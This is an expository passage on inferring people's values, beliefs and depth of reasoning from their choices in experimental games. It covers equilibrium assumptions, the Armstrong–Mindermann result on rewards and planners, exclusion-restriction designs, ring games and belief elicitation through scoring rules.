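In equilibrium, each firm expects the other to enter 40% of the time and enters if t is above 0.4c. Since 40% of firms have t above 0.253, 0.4c must equal 0.253, so c is 0.63. The data are the same in every row, so only the assumptions about beliefs make the estimate more precise. Very high costs also fit third-order rationality, because a firm can then believe that fear of competition will probably keep its rival out.

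Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer found a similar contrast when they simulated a version in which the firms know each other's profits. The true cost of competition was 0.5 for both firms. Assuming first-order rationality gave only minimum values for the two costs, whereas assuming Nash equilibrium narrowed them to a small region around the truth. Because the simulated firms did play Nash equilibrium, the experiment shows how much a correct assumption can narrow the estimates, but not how far a false one would distort them.

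Auctions are a simpler example. A first-order rational bidder who thinks that any positive bid might win never bids more than the object is worth to her. A bid of 5 therefore shows only that she values it at 5 or more. If two bidders were in equilibrium and all values were equally likely, the same bid would show that she values it at exactly 10.

The range of values that fit the choices can shrink to a single value even if the analyst doesn't assume equilibrium. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer prove this for second-order rational firms when the analyst observes something that makes the other firm almost certain to enter or stay out, which amounts to an exclusion restriction. But without more structure, the analyst cannot determine an individual's order of rationality, because everyone who is third-order rational is also first- and second-order rational.

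A minimum of 0.51 is a better answer than an estimate of 0.63 for an analyst who doubts that players are in equilibrium when they first meet. That minimum may be enough for a regulator who only wants to know whether competition costs firms more than some small amount, but it is not enough to predict how many firms a subsidy would attract.

### When both values and reasoning are unknown

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows neither what a person wants nor how the person decides. They describe a person by a reward function, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer may choose the planner freely. Their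 one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

Suppose that a woman always takes the larger of two sums of money. The obvious explanation is that she likes money and chooses well. But the following explanations fit too:

- she wants nothing at all and acts from fixed habit;
- she values each action she takes for its own sake;
- she wants to lose money and always picks what is worst by her own standards.

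Every account of a person's behaviour has a counterpart like the last explanation, in which all the person's values are reversed and every tendency to choose the better option becomes a tendency to choose the worse one. Both accounts make the same predictions. In the logit rule, the counterpart multiplies both λ and the payoffs by −1, which leaves their product unchanged.

Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, the loss under at least one reward function that fits her behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

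Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the explanation by fixed habit or a reversed explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Since the two together generate the behaviour, this program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The program for the fixed-habit explanation is barely longer than the shortest program for the behaviour, and reversing an explanation adds little more than two minus signs to its program.

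They argue that a realistic explanation is longer than one that attributes choices to habit. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts what they will pay for wine less. They support this conjecture with informal arguments, but they prove their results about habit and reversal, assuming a "reasonable" programming language. Even without the conjecture, the result about reversal means that an observer who relies on simplicity cannot tell what a person wants from its opposite.

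Experiments avoid this ambiguity by restricting payoffs or reasoning. In Chui and colleagues' experiment with a hidden value, estimation relied on the assumption that an extra unit of money was worth 1, and therefore that people prefer more money to less. Given this preference, choices show whether λ is positive, and a reversed explanation no longer fits.

Estimating v also required people to be as careful about goods as about money. If someone pursued money sensibly but always chose the goods she liked least, the estimate of v would have the wrong sign, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from her choices. The experiment's design ruled this out, but outside the laboratory the analyst has to assume it does not happen.

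Alternatively, an analyst can measure how people reason in games with known payoffs and use the result to infer payoffs in other games. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof then doesn't apply, because the measurements limit which planner the analyst can choose. But Kline's argument does apply, because people might follow a different rule in the other games. The analyst can check this only in new games where the payoffs are also known.

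Researchers can also specify the mistakes they expect people to make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, modelled biases such as short-sighted planning and inferred them together with people's preferences. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models similarly specify mistaken beliefs about other players. This approach works well if the list of mistakes is roughly right. Armstrong and Mindermann also see promise in starting with a planner that makes only random errors and adapting it to the systematic errors in the data.

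More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that every method needs normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that such judgements differ between cultures and individuals, and that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

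An analyst also needs such an assumption to classify fair choices as level-0 habits or preferences. An experiment could test whether people make fewer fair choices when they have more time to think. If they do not, the analyst still has to decide whether a habit of fairness counts as something people value.

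## Designing games that separate beliefs from payoffs

Identification often fails because different combinations of beliefs, payoffs and errors can explain the same choices. An experimenter who picks the games can prevent this by changing one of the three while holding the others fixed. The simplest way is to tell players what their partner will do. Another is to change only the partner's payoffs, which may change what a player expects the partner to do without changing what the player wants.

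### Telling players what their partner has chosen

Suppose the experimenter tells a player in the stag hunt what her partner has chosen, and she then makes her own choice. If the partner has chosen Stag, p is 1, and she chooses between 4 dollars for each of them and 3 dollars for herself with nothing for him. This is a dictator task, and her log-odds of choosing Stag are λ(1 + 4α), where α is again the weight she puts on her partner's money. If the partner has chosen Hare, p is 0 and her choice doesn't affect his payoff, so α drops out and the log-odds are −3λ.

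The table shows what this would reveal about five groups that all choose Stag 73% of the time in the original game. The first three rows are the three interpretations of the 73% at λ = 1.

| λ | α | p in the original game | Chooses Stag if the partner has chosen Stag | Chooses Stag if the partner has chosen Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 88% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 99% | 5% |
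| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 84% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 94% | 0.2% |

The last column reveals λ, and the column before it then gives α. The experimenter can also work out what players believed in the original game. If L stands for the log-odds of Stag, then

p = (L_original − L_Hare) / (L_Stag − L_Hare),

where the labels Stag and Hare refer to the partner's announced choice. In the second row, the log-odds are 1, −3 and 2, so p is 4/5. The formula for p also works if players dislike risk or inequality, because the expected advantage of Stag with an unknown partner is always an average of its advantages with the two known partners. It does require λ to stay the same in all three conditions, and people might choose more carefully when they don't have to guess.

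A high λ is hard to measure this way. At λ = 2, only one player in 400 would choose Stag after learning that her partner had chosen Hare, so a group of 100 would probably include no such player. The experimenter could instead pair people with a computer that always chooses Stag. Nobody else would gain from their choice, and the log-odds of choosing Stag would equal λ, so 73% of people would choose Stag at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 2. But the dispute about public-goods games suggests that some people treat a computer much like a human partner.

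Announcing a human partner's choice may also change what players want. Someone who learns that her partner trusted her by choosing Stag may repay him out of gratitude she would not otherwise feel. To avoid this, the experimenter can draw the partner's action at random and still pay him according to the outcome.

### Dictator choices first, then a game

Researchers can also measure people's concern for others in a task without strategic uncertainty, then use the result to infer those people's beliefs in a different game. *Preference Based Subjective Beliefs* (2018) applies this strategy, which Manski had proposed, to data from 288 students in Alicante.

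In the first phase, pairs of students chose among four divisions of money in each of 24 rounds, and a random draw determined whose choice counted. In the second phase, which also lasted 24 rounds, the chosen division became a contract for joint work. Each student received a fixed 40 units and decided whether to make an effort, which cost 10 units. Both got their full share of the contract if both made the effort, a quarter of it if only one did, and none of it if neither did.

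The analysis estimated the two Fehr–Schmidt weights from the first phase. For all students together, the weight on being behind (envy) was 0.30 and the weight on being ahead (guilt) was 0.72, although about half of the students, taken individually, could have been selfish. The analysis then held these weights fixed and estimated the beliefs that best explained the effort decisions.

Students with more envy seemed to expect more effort from their partners, and those with more guilt seemed to expect less. The paper explains this by arguing that people's tastes shape their beliefs. An envious person would find it painful to work while her partner does nothing, so she prefers to think that he will work too. If this is right, an analyst cannot assume that generous and selfish people expect the same of others.

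Unstable or badly measured tastes could produce the same pattern, though. Envy makes effort less attractive in this game, because a player who works alone ends up behind. If some students were less envious in the second phase than their dictator choices had suggested, they would work more often than the model predicts. Within the model, only a higher expectation of their partners' effort could account for the difference. Many of the individual estimates of envy and guilt were imprecise, so some students' envy could easily have been overestimated. A few dictator choices at the end of the experiment would help to show whether tastes had changed.

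### Changing only the other player's payoffs

Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, leave the uncertainty in place. They compare games that differ only in the payoffs of a player's opponent. This is an exclusion restriction because the change can affect what the player expects her opponent to do, but not her own payoff from any combination of actions.

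Suppose that both players choose between actions 0 and 1, and that B is her belief that her opponent will choose 1. Let α be the advantage of action 1 over action 0 if he chooses 0, and let α + β be its advantage if he chooses 1. (Both are payoff terms, and this α is not the weight on another person's money.) The expected advantage of action 1 is then

(1 − B)α + B(α + β) = α + βB.

She chooses action 1 if this advantage outweighs a random error. An analyst who knows how the errors are distributed can therefore convert the share of players choosing action 1 into their expected advantage, which Aguirregabiria and Xie call S. With logit errors, S is simply the log-odds, and α and β include the factor λ. This gives

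S = α + βB.

Now take three games with the same α and β. Subtracting the equation for game 1 from the other two removes α, and dividing one difference by the other removes β:

(S_3 − S_1) / (S_2 − S_1) = (B_3 − B_1) / (B_2 − B_1).

The left side comes from her choices and the right side contains only her beliefs. If the left side is 2, for example, her belief changed twice as much between games 1 and 3 as between games 1 and 2, whatever she wants from the game.

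This gives a test of whether players' beliefs are correct. If they are, B equals the share P of opponents who actually choose action 1, so the choices must satisfy

(S_3 − S_1) / (S_2 − S_1) = (P_3 − P_1) / (P_2 − P_1).

Beliefs can pass this test without being correct. Players who think every change in their opponents' behaviour is half its actual size would still have the right ratio, because the factor of one half cancels out.

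The test leaves two numbers unknown: the belief in game 1 and the change in belief between games 1 and 2. If the analyst knows both, the rest follows:

β = (S_2 − S_1) / (B_2 − B_1) and α = S_1 − βB_1.

Aguirregabiria and Xie suggest assuming that beliefs are correct in two of the games, or relying on what players say they expect. Announcing the opponent's action would also work, since it sets the belief B to 0 in one game and 1 in another.

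In Aguirregabiria and Xie's model, players care only about their own money, which limits the method's use for inferring values. If a player also cares about her opponent's money, changing his monetary payoffs changes her utility too, and the exclusion restriction fails.

A careful choice of payoffs can avoid this in the stag hunt. Let the partner earn h dollars from Hare instead of 3, and let w be the weight that the player puts on her partner's money. The expected advantage of Stag is still 4p(1 + w) − 3. Her choice doesn't affect whether he receives h, so the term (1 − p)hw appears in both expected payoffs and cancels out. A higher h can therefore change the advantage of Stag only by lowering p, since it gives the partner more reason to choose Hare. If h is at least 3, this also holds for the Fehr–Schmidt and Charness–Rabin payoff functions, because she is then never ahead of a partner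 who chooses Hare. An experimenter could therefore use values of h such as 3, 3.3 and 3.6 even with players who care about each other.

### Matching pennies with one changed payoff

Aguirregabiria and Xie apply their test to an experiment by Goeree and Holt (2001). Fifty students, half of them row players and half column players, each played three versions of matching pennies, in which each player chose 0 or 1. The column player earned 80 cents if their choices differed and 40 cents if they matched. The row player earned 40 cents if their choices differed and 80 cents if both chose 1. The row player's payoff when both chose 0 was the only payoff that changed between games.

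| | Row player's payoff if both choose 0 | Row players choosing 1 | Column players choosing 1 | S for column players (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 80 cents | 52% | 52% | 0.08 |
| **Game 2** | 320 cents | 4% | 84% | 1.66 |
| **Game 3** | 44 cents | 92% | 20% | −1.39 |

The column players' own payoffs never changed, but their choices did. The ratio of the differences in S is −1.47/1.58, or −0.93. If the column players' beliefs were correct, this ratio should equal the ratio of the changes in the row players' behaviour, which is 0.40/−0.48, or −0.83. The two are close, and none of Aguirregabiria and Xie's tests rejected the hypothesis that beliefs were correct. But with only 25 players in each role, the tests could have detected only large errors.

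The column player gains as much from action 1 when the row player chooses 0 as she loses from it when he chooses 1. So β = −2α and S = α(1 − 2B), which leaves only one unknown number. If column players' beliefs were correct in game 2, α is 1.66/0.92, or 1.80. Their choices in game 3 then imply that they expected 88% of row players to choose 1, close to the actual 92%.

But suppose the column players expected 27% of row players to choose 1 in game 2, about halfway between an even split and the true 4%. Then α is 3.60, and the implied belief in game 3 is 69%, again about halfway between an even split and the true share. This explanation fits the column players' choices exactly as well as the first, although it makes the difference between 80 and 40 cents count twice as much. The experiment shows that column players adjusted to the row players' incentives in the right direction and in roughly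 the right proportion, but not whether they adjusted far enough.

In the second game, a column player who is sure that the row player will choose 0 gains 40 cents by choosing 1, but this costs the row player 280 cents. She prefers 1 only if she values a cent for him at less than a seventh of a cent for herself. Since 84% of column players chose 1, most of them were probably not very generous to their opponents in this game.

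We learn much less about the row players, because their own payoffs changed. The 96% who chose 0 in game 2 may have expected column players to choose 0 too, or they may have valued 320 cents far more than 80. Goeree and Holt thought that row players followed their own payoffs without considering how column players would react. Aguirregabiria and Xie point out that confirming this would require a game that changes only the column player's payoffs.

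### Beliefs about coordination

The second application uses an experiment by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009), in which groups of 4, 7 or 10 people faced a decision similar to the stag hunt. Each person could take a safe payment, which ranged from 1.50 to 13.50 euros, or choose a risky action that paid 15 euros if enough of the other members chose it too, and nothing otherwise. The required share was at least a third, two thirds or all of the others, depending on the treatment. The required share and the group size affect the chance of success but not what a player earns from success or failure, so Aguirregabiria and Xie used them in the same way as a change in an opponent's payoffs.

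Players' beliefs often failed the test when the safe payment was low. The table gives the estimates for groups of seven with a safe payment of 3 euros, assuming that beliefs were correct in selected other treatments with the same safe payment.

| How many of the others must take the risk | Players' estimated belief that enough will | Actual probability that enough will |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 27% | 7% |
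| **Two thirds** | 36% | 77% |
| **One third** | 56% | Over 99% |

Players seem to have realised that a stricter requirement makes success less likely, but greatly underestimated how much less likely. An analyst who assumed that players' beliefs were correct would probably conclude that the many who refused an almost certain 15 euros were extremely averse to risk.

Aguirregabiria and Xie also estimated how much players valued each sum of money. Their players liked risk when the sums were small and disliked it when they were larger, so they didn't fit either of the usual assumptions, that people value money in proportion to its amount or that they are always averse to risk. One estimate was clearly wrong, because it made 13.50 euros worth less than a smaller sum. Aguirregabiria and Xie attribute this to having assumed correct beliefs in treatments where players' beliefs were wrong but their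 test had not detected it.

A similar problem arises if the players care about each other. One player's risky choice can determine whether the rest of the group succeeds, and the requirement affects how often this happens. Changing the requirement would therefore affect these players' payoffs as well as their beliefs.

### Doing without a known error distribution

To convert choice shares into S, an analyst must know the distribution of the errors. Aguirregabiria and Xie tried three distributions. The conclusions about matching pennies were the same under all three, but those about the coordination game depended on the distribution. With a safe payment of 7.50 euros, the test rejected the hypothesis of correct beliefs under exponential errors (p = 0.03) but not under normal or logit errors (p = 0.21 and 0.24).

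Their main model also assumes that people's tastes and beliefs differ only through random deviations from a common average, and that these deviations are independent of the payoffs in the game. The published version, *Identification of Non-Equilibrium Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (2021), gives conditions for recovering each individual's payoffs and beliefs without restricting how people differ. The method also requires players to change their choices from game to game. If nearly everybody chooses the same action throughout, S_2 − S_1 is close to zero and the ratio becomes useless.

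An experimenter can measure the expected advantage of one action without knowing the error distribution by adding a bonus for the other. The bonus varies at random from player to player, and each player knows only her own. If errors have a median of zero, the bonus at which players choose both actions equally often equals that advantage. In the stag hunt, 73% of players choose Stag at λ = 1, which implies that its expected advantage is one dollar, so a one-dollar bonus for Hare should reduce that share to half. The bonus also provides a scale for payoffs, if players value it equally.

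Xie (2022), in *Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors*, uses only data on choices. In games with two actions, if a player chooses an action equally often in two situations, its expected advantage over the other action must be the same in both, whatever the distribution of errors. If her own payoffs are also the same in both situations, her belief about her opponents' behaviour must be the same too. If her opponents actually behave differently in the two situations, that belief must be wrong in at least one of them.

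Xie shows that an analyst can recover the payoffs and the error distribution by comparing situations with equal choice shares, if players' beliefs are correct at a limited number of payoff values. In a two-player game, the analyst can also recover the players' beliefs at all other payoff values. Xie argues that firms, for example, may predict their competitors well under familiar conditions and badly under unfamiliar ones.

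This assumption is much weaker than assuming correct beliefs throughout, but it requires much more data. Payoffs must vary continuously, so three games are not enough. People playing a game for the first time also have no familiar conditions to learn from, so an experimenter may have to create some by announcing what the partner will do.

### Chains of players

Exclusion restrictions can also reveal how many steps people reason. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, placed four players, numbered 1 to 4, in a ring. Each player's earnings depend only on their own action and the next player's, and player 4 is followed by player 1. One of player 4's three actions is best for him whatever player 1 does.

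Kneeland used two such games, which differ only in player 4's payoffs, so that player 4's best action is different in each. A rational subject in position 4 should change her action between the games. A subject in position 3 has a reason to change only if she expects player 4 to be rational. In position 2, she must also expect player 3 to expect this, and so on round the ring. Each subject played all four positions in both games, and Kneeland inferred each subject's depth of reasoning from the positions in which that subject changed her action.

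| Order of rationality | Positions in which the subject changes her action | Share of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | No consistent pattern | 7% |
| **1** | 4 | 22% |
| **2** | 4 and 3 | 27% |
| **3** | 4, 3 and 2 | 22% |
| **4 or higher** | All four | 22% |

In total, 93% of subjects were at least first-order rational, 71% at least second-order, 44% at least third-order and 22% at least fourth-order.

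The analyst can use this method without knowing what level-0 players do, because it assumes only that a subject of order k ignores payoffs k or more steps away from her own. Any level-0 player who ignores payoffs satisfies this assumption, including one who chooses at random. Concern for others is also less of a problem than in a two-player game, because subjects in positions 2 and 3 cannot affect player 4's earnings and so have no altruistic reason to react when his payoffs change.

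Jin (2016), in *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory*, examined how much the results depend on the payoffs. In one of Kneeland's games, the equilibrium actions for players 1 to 3 also had the largest total payoff summed across the opponent's possible choices, so a subject could choose them without thinking about anyone else. In both games, some of the wrong actions were unattractive because they had the lowest totals and could yield a payoff of zero.

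Jin first removed both features and found almost the same distribution of orders, with over 40% of subjects at the third order or higher. In a second pair of games, Jin gave some equilibrium actions the lowest totals and a possible payoff of zero, and the share at the third order or higher fell to 10%. In one of these games, only 11% of subjects chose the equilibrium action in position 1, compared with 83% in Kneeland's easiest game. In position 4, 99% still chose correctly.

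These subjects may have reasoned less deeply, or they may have worked out the equilibrium but been unwilling to risk earning nothing if someone else made a mistake. The ring game therefore does not fully separate depth of reasoning from payoffs, because an action that depends on others being rational is also risky.

Jin's subjects also fitted the predicted patterns less well. About 17% in the first pair of games and 35% in the second were rational in position 4 but did not match the predicted pattern for any order, compared with one of the 80 subjects in Kneeland's main treatment. Time pressure may have contributed, since Jin gave subjects at most 60 seconds per game, while Kneeland made hers wait 90 seconds before choosing.

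Another problem is that people sometimes change their action even when the game stays the same. *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lim and Xiong (2016) in which people played identical ring games more than once and up to 77% changed their action at least once. A change between Kneeland's two games may therefore be an accident, so an experimenter should repeat some games unchanged to measure how often people switch anyway.

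Cerigioni and colleagues also suspect that the ring leads people to reason step by step, because its structure makes the steps easy to see. They compared it with games whose structure suggests no single order of reasoning, and found more people at the highest order in the ring. Subjects who played the ring games first also reached higher orders in the other games. Kneeland's shares may therefore better reflect how far people can reason with some guidance than how far they do reason in an ordinary game.

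A low order of rationality can reflect limited ability or a low opinion of others' rationality. To separate these explanations, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023, *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*) had subjects play ring games and guessing games against computers the subjects knew were fully rational. In another treatment, subjects played against choices people had made earlier. Nobody else could gain from a subject's choice in either treatment, so social preferences played no part.

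Subjects reached higher orders against the computers, which suggests that doubts about other people had been holding some of them back. About 38% showed the same order in both kinds of game, compared with 32% expected by chance. Against human choices, the share was not significantly higher than chance. Jin instead used games in which players moved one after another, and concluded that over half of the subjects who reasoned two or three steps could not have gone further. Depth of reasoning thus seems to be partly a fixed limit and partly a belief that depends on the opponent, so a depth measured against one group of opponents may not hold against another.

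### A checklist for choosing games

- Include some decisions in which players know what the other person will do, and use them to measure payoffs and noise.
- To study beliefs, use at least three games that differ only in the other player's payoffs. If players may care about each other, change only amounts that their own choices cannot affect.
- Decide in advance how to fix the two numbers that the ratio test leaves unknown.
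- Avoid games in which nearly everybody will choose the same action.
- Make sure that the action that requires the most reasoning is not also the safest or the most eye-catching in every game, or the riskiest.
- Repeat at least one game without any changes.
- Analyse the choices under more than one error distribution.

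## Asking people what they expect others to do

An experimenter can also ask players what they expect others to do, as Manski recommended. Economists call this belief elicitation. In the stag hunt, the log-odds of choosing Stag are λ[4p(1 + α) − 3], which is linear in p. Suppose that players who expect the other player to choose Stag with probability p = 0.5 choose it 27% of the time, and players who are sure the other will choose it (p = 1) do so 73% of the time. Their log-odds are −1 and 1, and only λ = 1 and α = 0 fit both. Stated beliefs can therefore replace the announcements and payoff changes used in the previous designs, provided that both groups have the same λ and α and that people act on the beliefs they state.

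### Paying for honest answers

People may not think hard about a question if nothing depends on the answer, so experimenters often pay for accuracy. The usual method is the quadratic scoring rule. Suppose that the highest possible payment is 10 dollars and a player reports a probability q that her partner will choose Stag. She receives

10[1 − (1 − q)²] dollars if he chooses Stag, and 10[1 − q²] dollars if he chooses Hare.

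The table shows her payments if she really believes that the probability is 0.8.

| Reported probability | Payment if he chooses Stag | Payment if he chooses Hare | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| **0.74** | 9.32 | 4.52 | 8.36 |
| **0.8** | 9.60 | 3.60 | 8.40 |
| **1** | 10.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 |

A player with belief p who reports q lowers her expected payment by 10(p − q)² dollars, so she earns the most on average by reporting her true belief, p.

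This holds only for someone who maximises her average payment. A report of 0.5 pays the same whatever happens, so a risk-averse player moves her report towards it. If her payoff is the square root of the money, her best report is 0.74, and the analyst will underestimate her confidence. The game can also distort reports. A player who has chosen Stag loses money if her partner chooses Hare, and she can insure herself by reporting a lower probability of Stag. Experimenters can prevent this by paying for either the game or the reported belief, but not both.

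Small payments reduce the problem of risk aversion. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, paid at most 10 cents per answer, too little for most people to worry about risk. But a player who thinks the probability is 0.8 and reports 0.5 then loses less than a cent on average, so she has little reason to answer carefully.

The binarised scoring rule turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. A report of 0.8 gives the player a 96% chance of the prize if her partner chooses Stag and a 36% chance if he chooses Hare. Because she either wins the prize or doesn't, she should maximise her chance of winning whatever her attitude to risk. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) used this rule with a prize of 7 euros. The rule may not fully remove the effect of risk attitudes, since Goeree and colleagues found apparent risk aversion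 even in games that paid in lottery tickets. A risk-averse player who treats chances of a prize like money will still move her report towards 0.5.

Alempaki and colleagues used a simpler rule. They asked players to guess how many of the ten opponents would take an action, and paid 5 pounds if a randomly selected guess was exactly right. Risk aversion doesn't matter here either, but the rule rewards reporting the most likely number rather than the average. Suppose a player thinks there is a 50% chance that all ten will choose Stag, and otherwise considers every number from 0 to 9 equally likely. She should answer 10, although she expects 7.25 on average.

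### Fairness with and without correct beliefs

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population Using Experimental Decisions*, used stated beliefs to find out why people make fair offers in the ultimatum game. Their subjects came from a representative panel of the Dutch population. Each of 377 proposers divided 1,000 points, worth 10 euros, by choosing one of eight offers. The researchers left out the equal split, so the closest offers were 450, which 39% of proposers chose, and 550, which 53% chose. Another 335 people said which of the eight offers they would accept.

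After choosing an offer, about half of the proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer, and the rest estimated how many would refuse. Bellemare and colleagues did not pay for accuracy, citing earlier studies in which payment made no significant difference. In their fitted model, the wording of the question shifts the stated chance of acceptance by about 26 percentage points for an offer of 700, but by only about 6 points for an offer of 450. They assumed that proposers' actual beliefs lay halfway between the two sets of answers.

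Bellemare and colleagues combined these beliefs with a version of the Fehr–Schmidt payoff function that adds squared terms, so that dislike of inequality need not grow in proportion to the gap. Here a is again the weight on being behind and b the weight on being ahead. In a supplement, they report how the average weights change if the analyst instead assumes that proposers knew the true acceptance rates.

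| | Using stated beliefs | Assuming correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposers: weight on being behind (a)** | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| **Proposers: weight on being ahead (b)** | 1.31 | 3.12 |
| **Responders: weight on being behind (a)** | 1.59 | 1.83 |
| **Responders: weight on being ahead (b)** | 1.74 | 1.90 |

The proposers' weights more than double, while the responders', whose decisions involve no guesswork, barely move.

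The difference comes from proposers' pessimism. Responders accepted 93% of offers of 450 and 92% of offers of 550, but the fitted model implies that proposers expected acceptance rates of only about 55% and 59%. A proposer who offers 550 instead of 450 gives up about 98 points of expected earnings at the true rates, but only about 37 at the rates she expected. If we ignore the squared terms and any dislike of being behind, she prefers the larger offer when b exceeds 1.05 at the true rates, or 0.67 at the expected ones. An analyst who assumes that proposers' beliefs are correct therefore needs a stronger taste for fairness to explain the same offer.

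Bellemare and colleagues then tested both sets of estimates on people who had played a dictator game, where the predictions depend only on the estimated preferences and not on beliefs.

| Offer in the dictator game | Actual share | Predicted using stated beliefs | Predicted assuming correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 7% | 7% | 67% |
| **450 points** | 51% | 44% | 2% |
| **550 points** | 25% | 31% | 29% |

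The estimates with correct beliefs predict so much selfishness, despite their larger weight on being ahead, because of the squared terms. These make the dislike of being ahead weaken so quickly as the gap grows that many people are predicted to prefer taking everything to sharing almost equally. Almost nobody offered less than 300 points in the ultimatum game, so the data contained little to correct this mistake.

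The stated beliefs also distinguished people who made similar offers for different reasons. According to the estimates, young and highly educated men made fair offers largely because they feared a refusal, whereas older and less educated men made them because they disliked inequality. The dictator test is good evidence that stated beliefs can improve estimates of what people value. But it compares stated beliefs only with the assumption that everybody knew the true acceptance rates, so the beliefs could be quite inaccurate and still do better than that assumption.

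### Two reasons to defect

Stated beliefs can also help measure depth of reasoning. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied 394 students who each played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with changing partners. In each round, each player earned 25 if both defected, or 32, 40 or 48, depending on the group, if both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. Each game had a 75% chance of continuing after each round, so games lasted four rounds on average.

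Before each repeated game, students chose one of ten strategies, such as always defecting, always cooperating, or tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely other players were to choose each strategy, and the quadratic scoring rule determined their payment. In the first game, the researchers mentioned the belief question only after students had chosen their strategies.

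A level-1 player expects others to pick among the ten strategies at random. When joint cooperation pays 32 per round, her best response is to always defect. Against a tit-for-tat player, she earns 50 in the first round and 25 in each later round, or 125 on average, which is almost as much as the 128 she would earn by cooperating throughout. She earns 200 instead of 128 against someone who always cooperates, and 100 instead of 48 against someone who always defects. A level-2 player expects others to reason like this and defect, and her best response is to defect too. Both players make the same choice, but when asked what they expect others to do, the level-1 player should give each strategy a probability of 10% and the level-2 player should put most of the probability on defection.

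Few people state exactly these beliefs, so Gill and Rosokha allow an error of up to η, measured as the proportion of payoff lost, from 0 to 1. A student counts as level 1 if her stated beliefs are within η of uniform, and as level 2 if they are within η of some mixture of strategies that a level-1 player might choose. At either level, her strategy must also be within η of the best response to her stated beliefs. With η = 0.1, for example, her strategy must earn at least 90% of what the best response would earn, and her stated beliefs must earn at least 90% of the score that a perfect report would earn if the beliefs of that level were true.

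Hardly anybody fits either level if η is very small, and many people fit both if it is large, so Gill and Rosokha choose the η that puts as many students as possible into exactly one level. This η is 0.113 in the first game and 0.118 in the last.

| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1 only** | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| **Level 2 only** | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| **Both** | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| **Neither** | 30.7% | 34.1% |

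Even with both kinds of data, the method assigns a single level to only 35% of students in the first game and 40% in the last. Lowering η until only one level remained would place the students who fit two levels, but the result would then depend on small differences in stated beliefs.

The labels may also be wrong. A student who has no idea what others will do, or does not want to think about it, may enter 10% for every strategy and look like a level-1 player. By the last game, students had watched 24 partners, so they may have learned to expect defection from experience rather than by reasoning. But students with better scores on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2, which supports Gill and Rosokha's interpretation. Among students with a single level, those who scored one standard deviation higher were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2.

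The main limitation for inferring values is that Gill and Rosokha treat money as the payoff. When joint cooperation paid 32, every student who chose to always cooperate in the first game fitted neither level. The researchers suggest that this category includes some unsophisticated players, but some of these students may instead have cared about their partners. An analyst could use the same stated beliefs to estimate α rather than fixing it at zero.

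### When people do not act on their stated beliefs

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), subjects played 14 games with three actions per player and stated what they expected their opponents to do. Wolff and Folli, who compare this study with others, report that 52% of the subjects' choices were best responses to their stated beliefs, or 59% when they stated their beliefs first. The rates in the other studies range from 56% to 89%. The highest comes from games with two actions, where random choice would produce a rate of 50%.

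Noise alone doesn't explain the mismatch between choices and stated beliefs in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's data. They estimated a model that allows errors in both, and still rejected the hypothesis that the same underlying beliefs produced the choices and the statements. Their subjects seemed to think more deeply about their opponents when stating beliefs than when choosing.

This would seriously distort an estimate of values. Suppose a selfish stag hunter with λ = 1 plays as if her partner were equally likely to choose either action, and so chooses Stag 27% of the time. When the experimenter asks how likely her partner is to choose Stag, she thinks one step further and says 0.27. An analyst who uses that answer would solve 4 × 0.27 × (1 + α) − 3 = −1, get α = 0.85, and wrongly conclude that she cares almost as much about her partner's money as about her own.

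Perhaps people are responding to their beliefs but want something other than money. Alempaki and colleagues tested this using their subjects' rankings of the possible earnings. In 44 of the 100 subjects, the rankings showed a clear dislike of inequality. For them, the share of best responses rose from 54% to 61% when the researchers judged best responses by the rankings instead of by money. For the 55 subjects who seemed selfish, it stayed at 55%. Allowing for risk aversion made no difference on average, though subjects were less likely to choose a best response if it could lead to the lowest payoff in the game.

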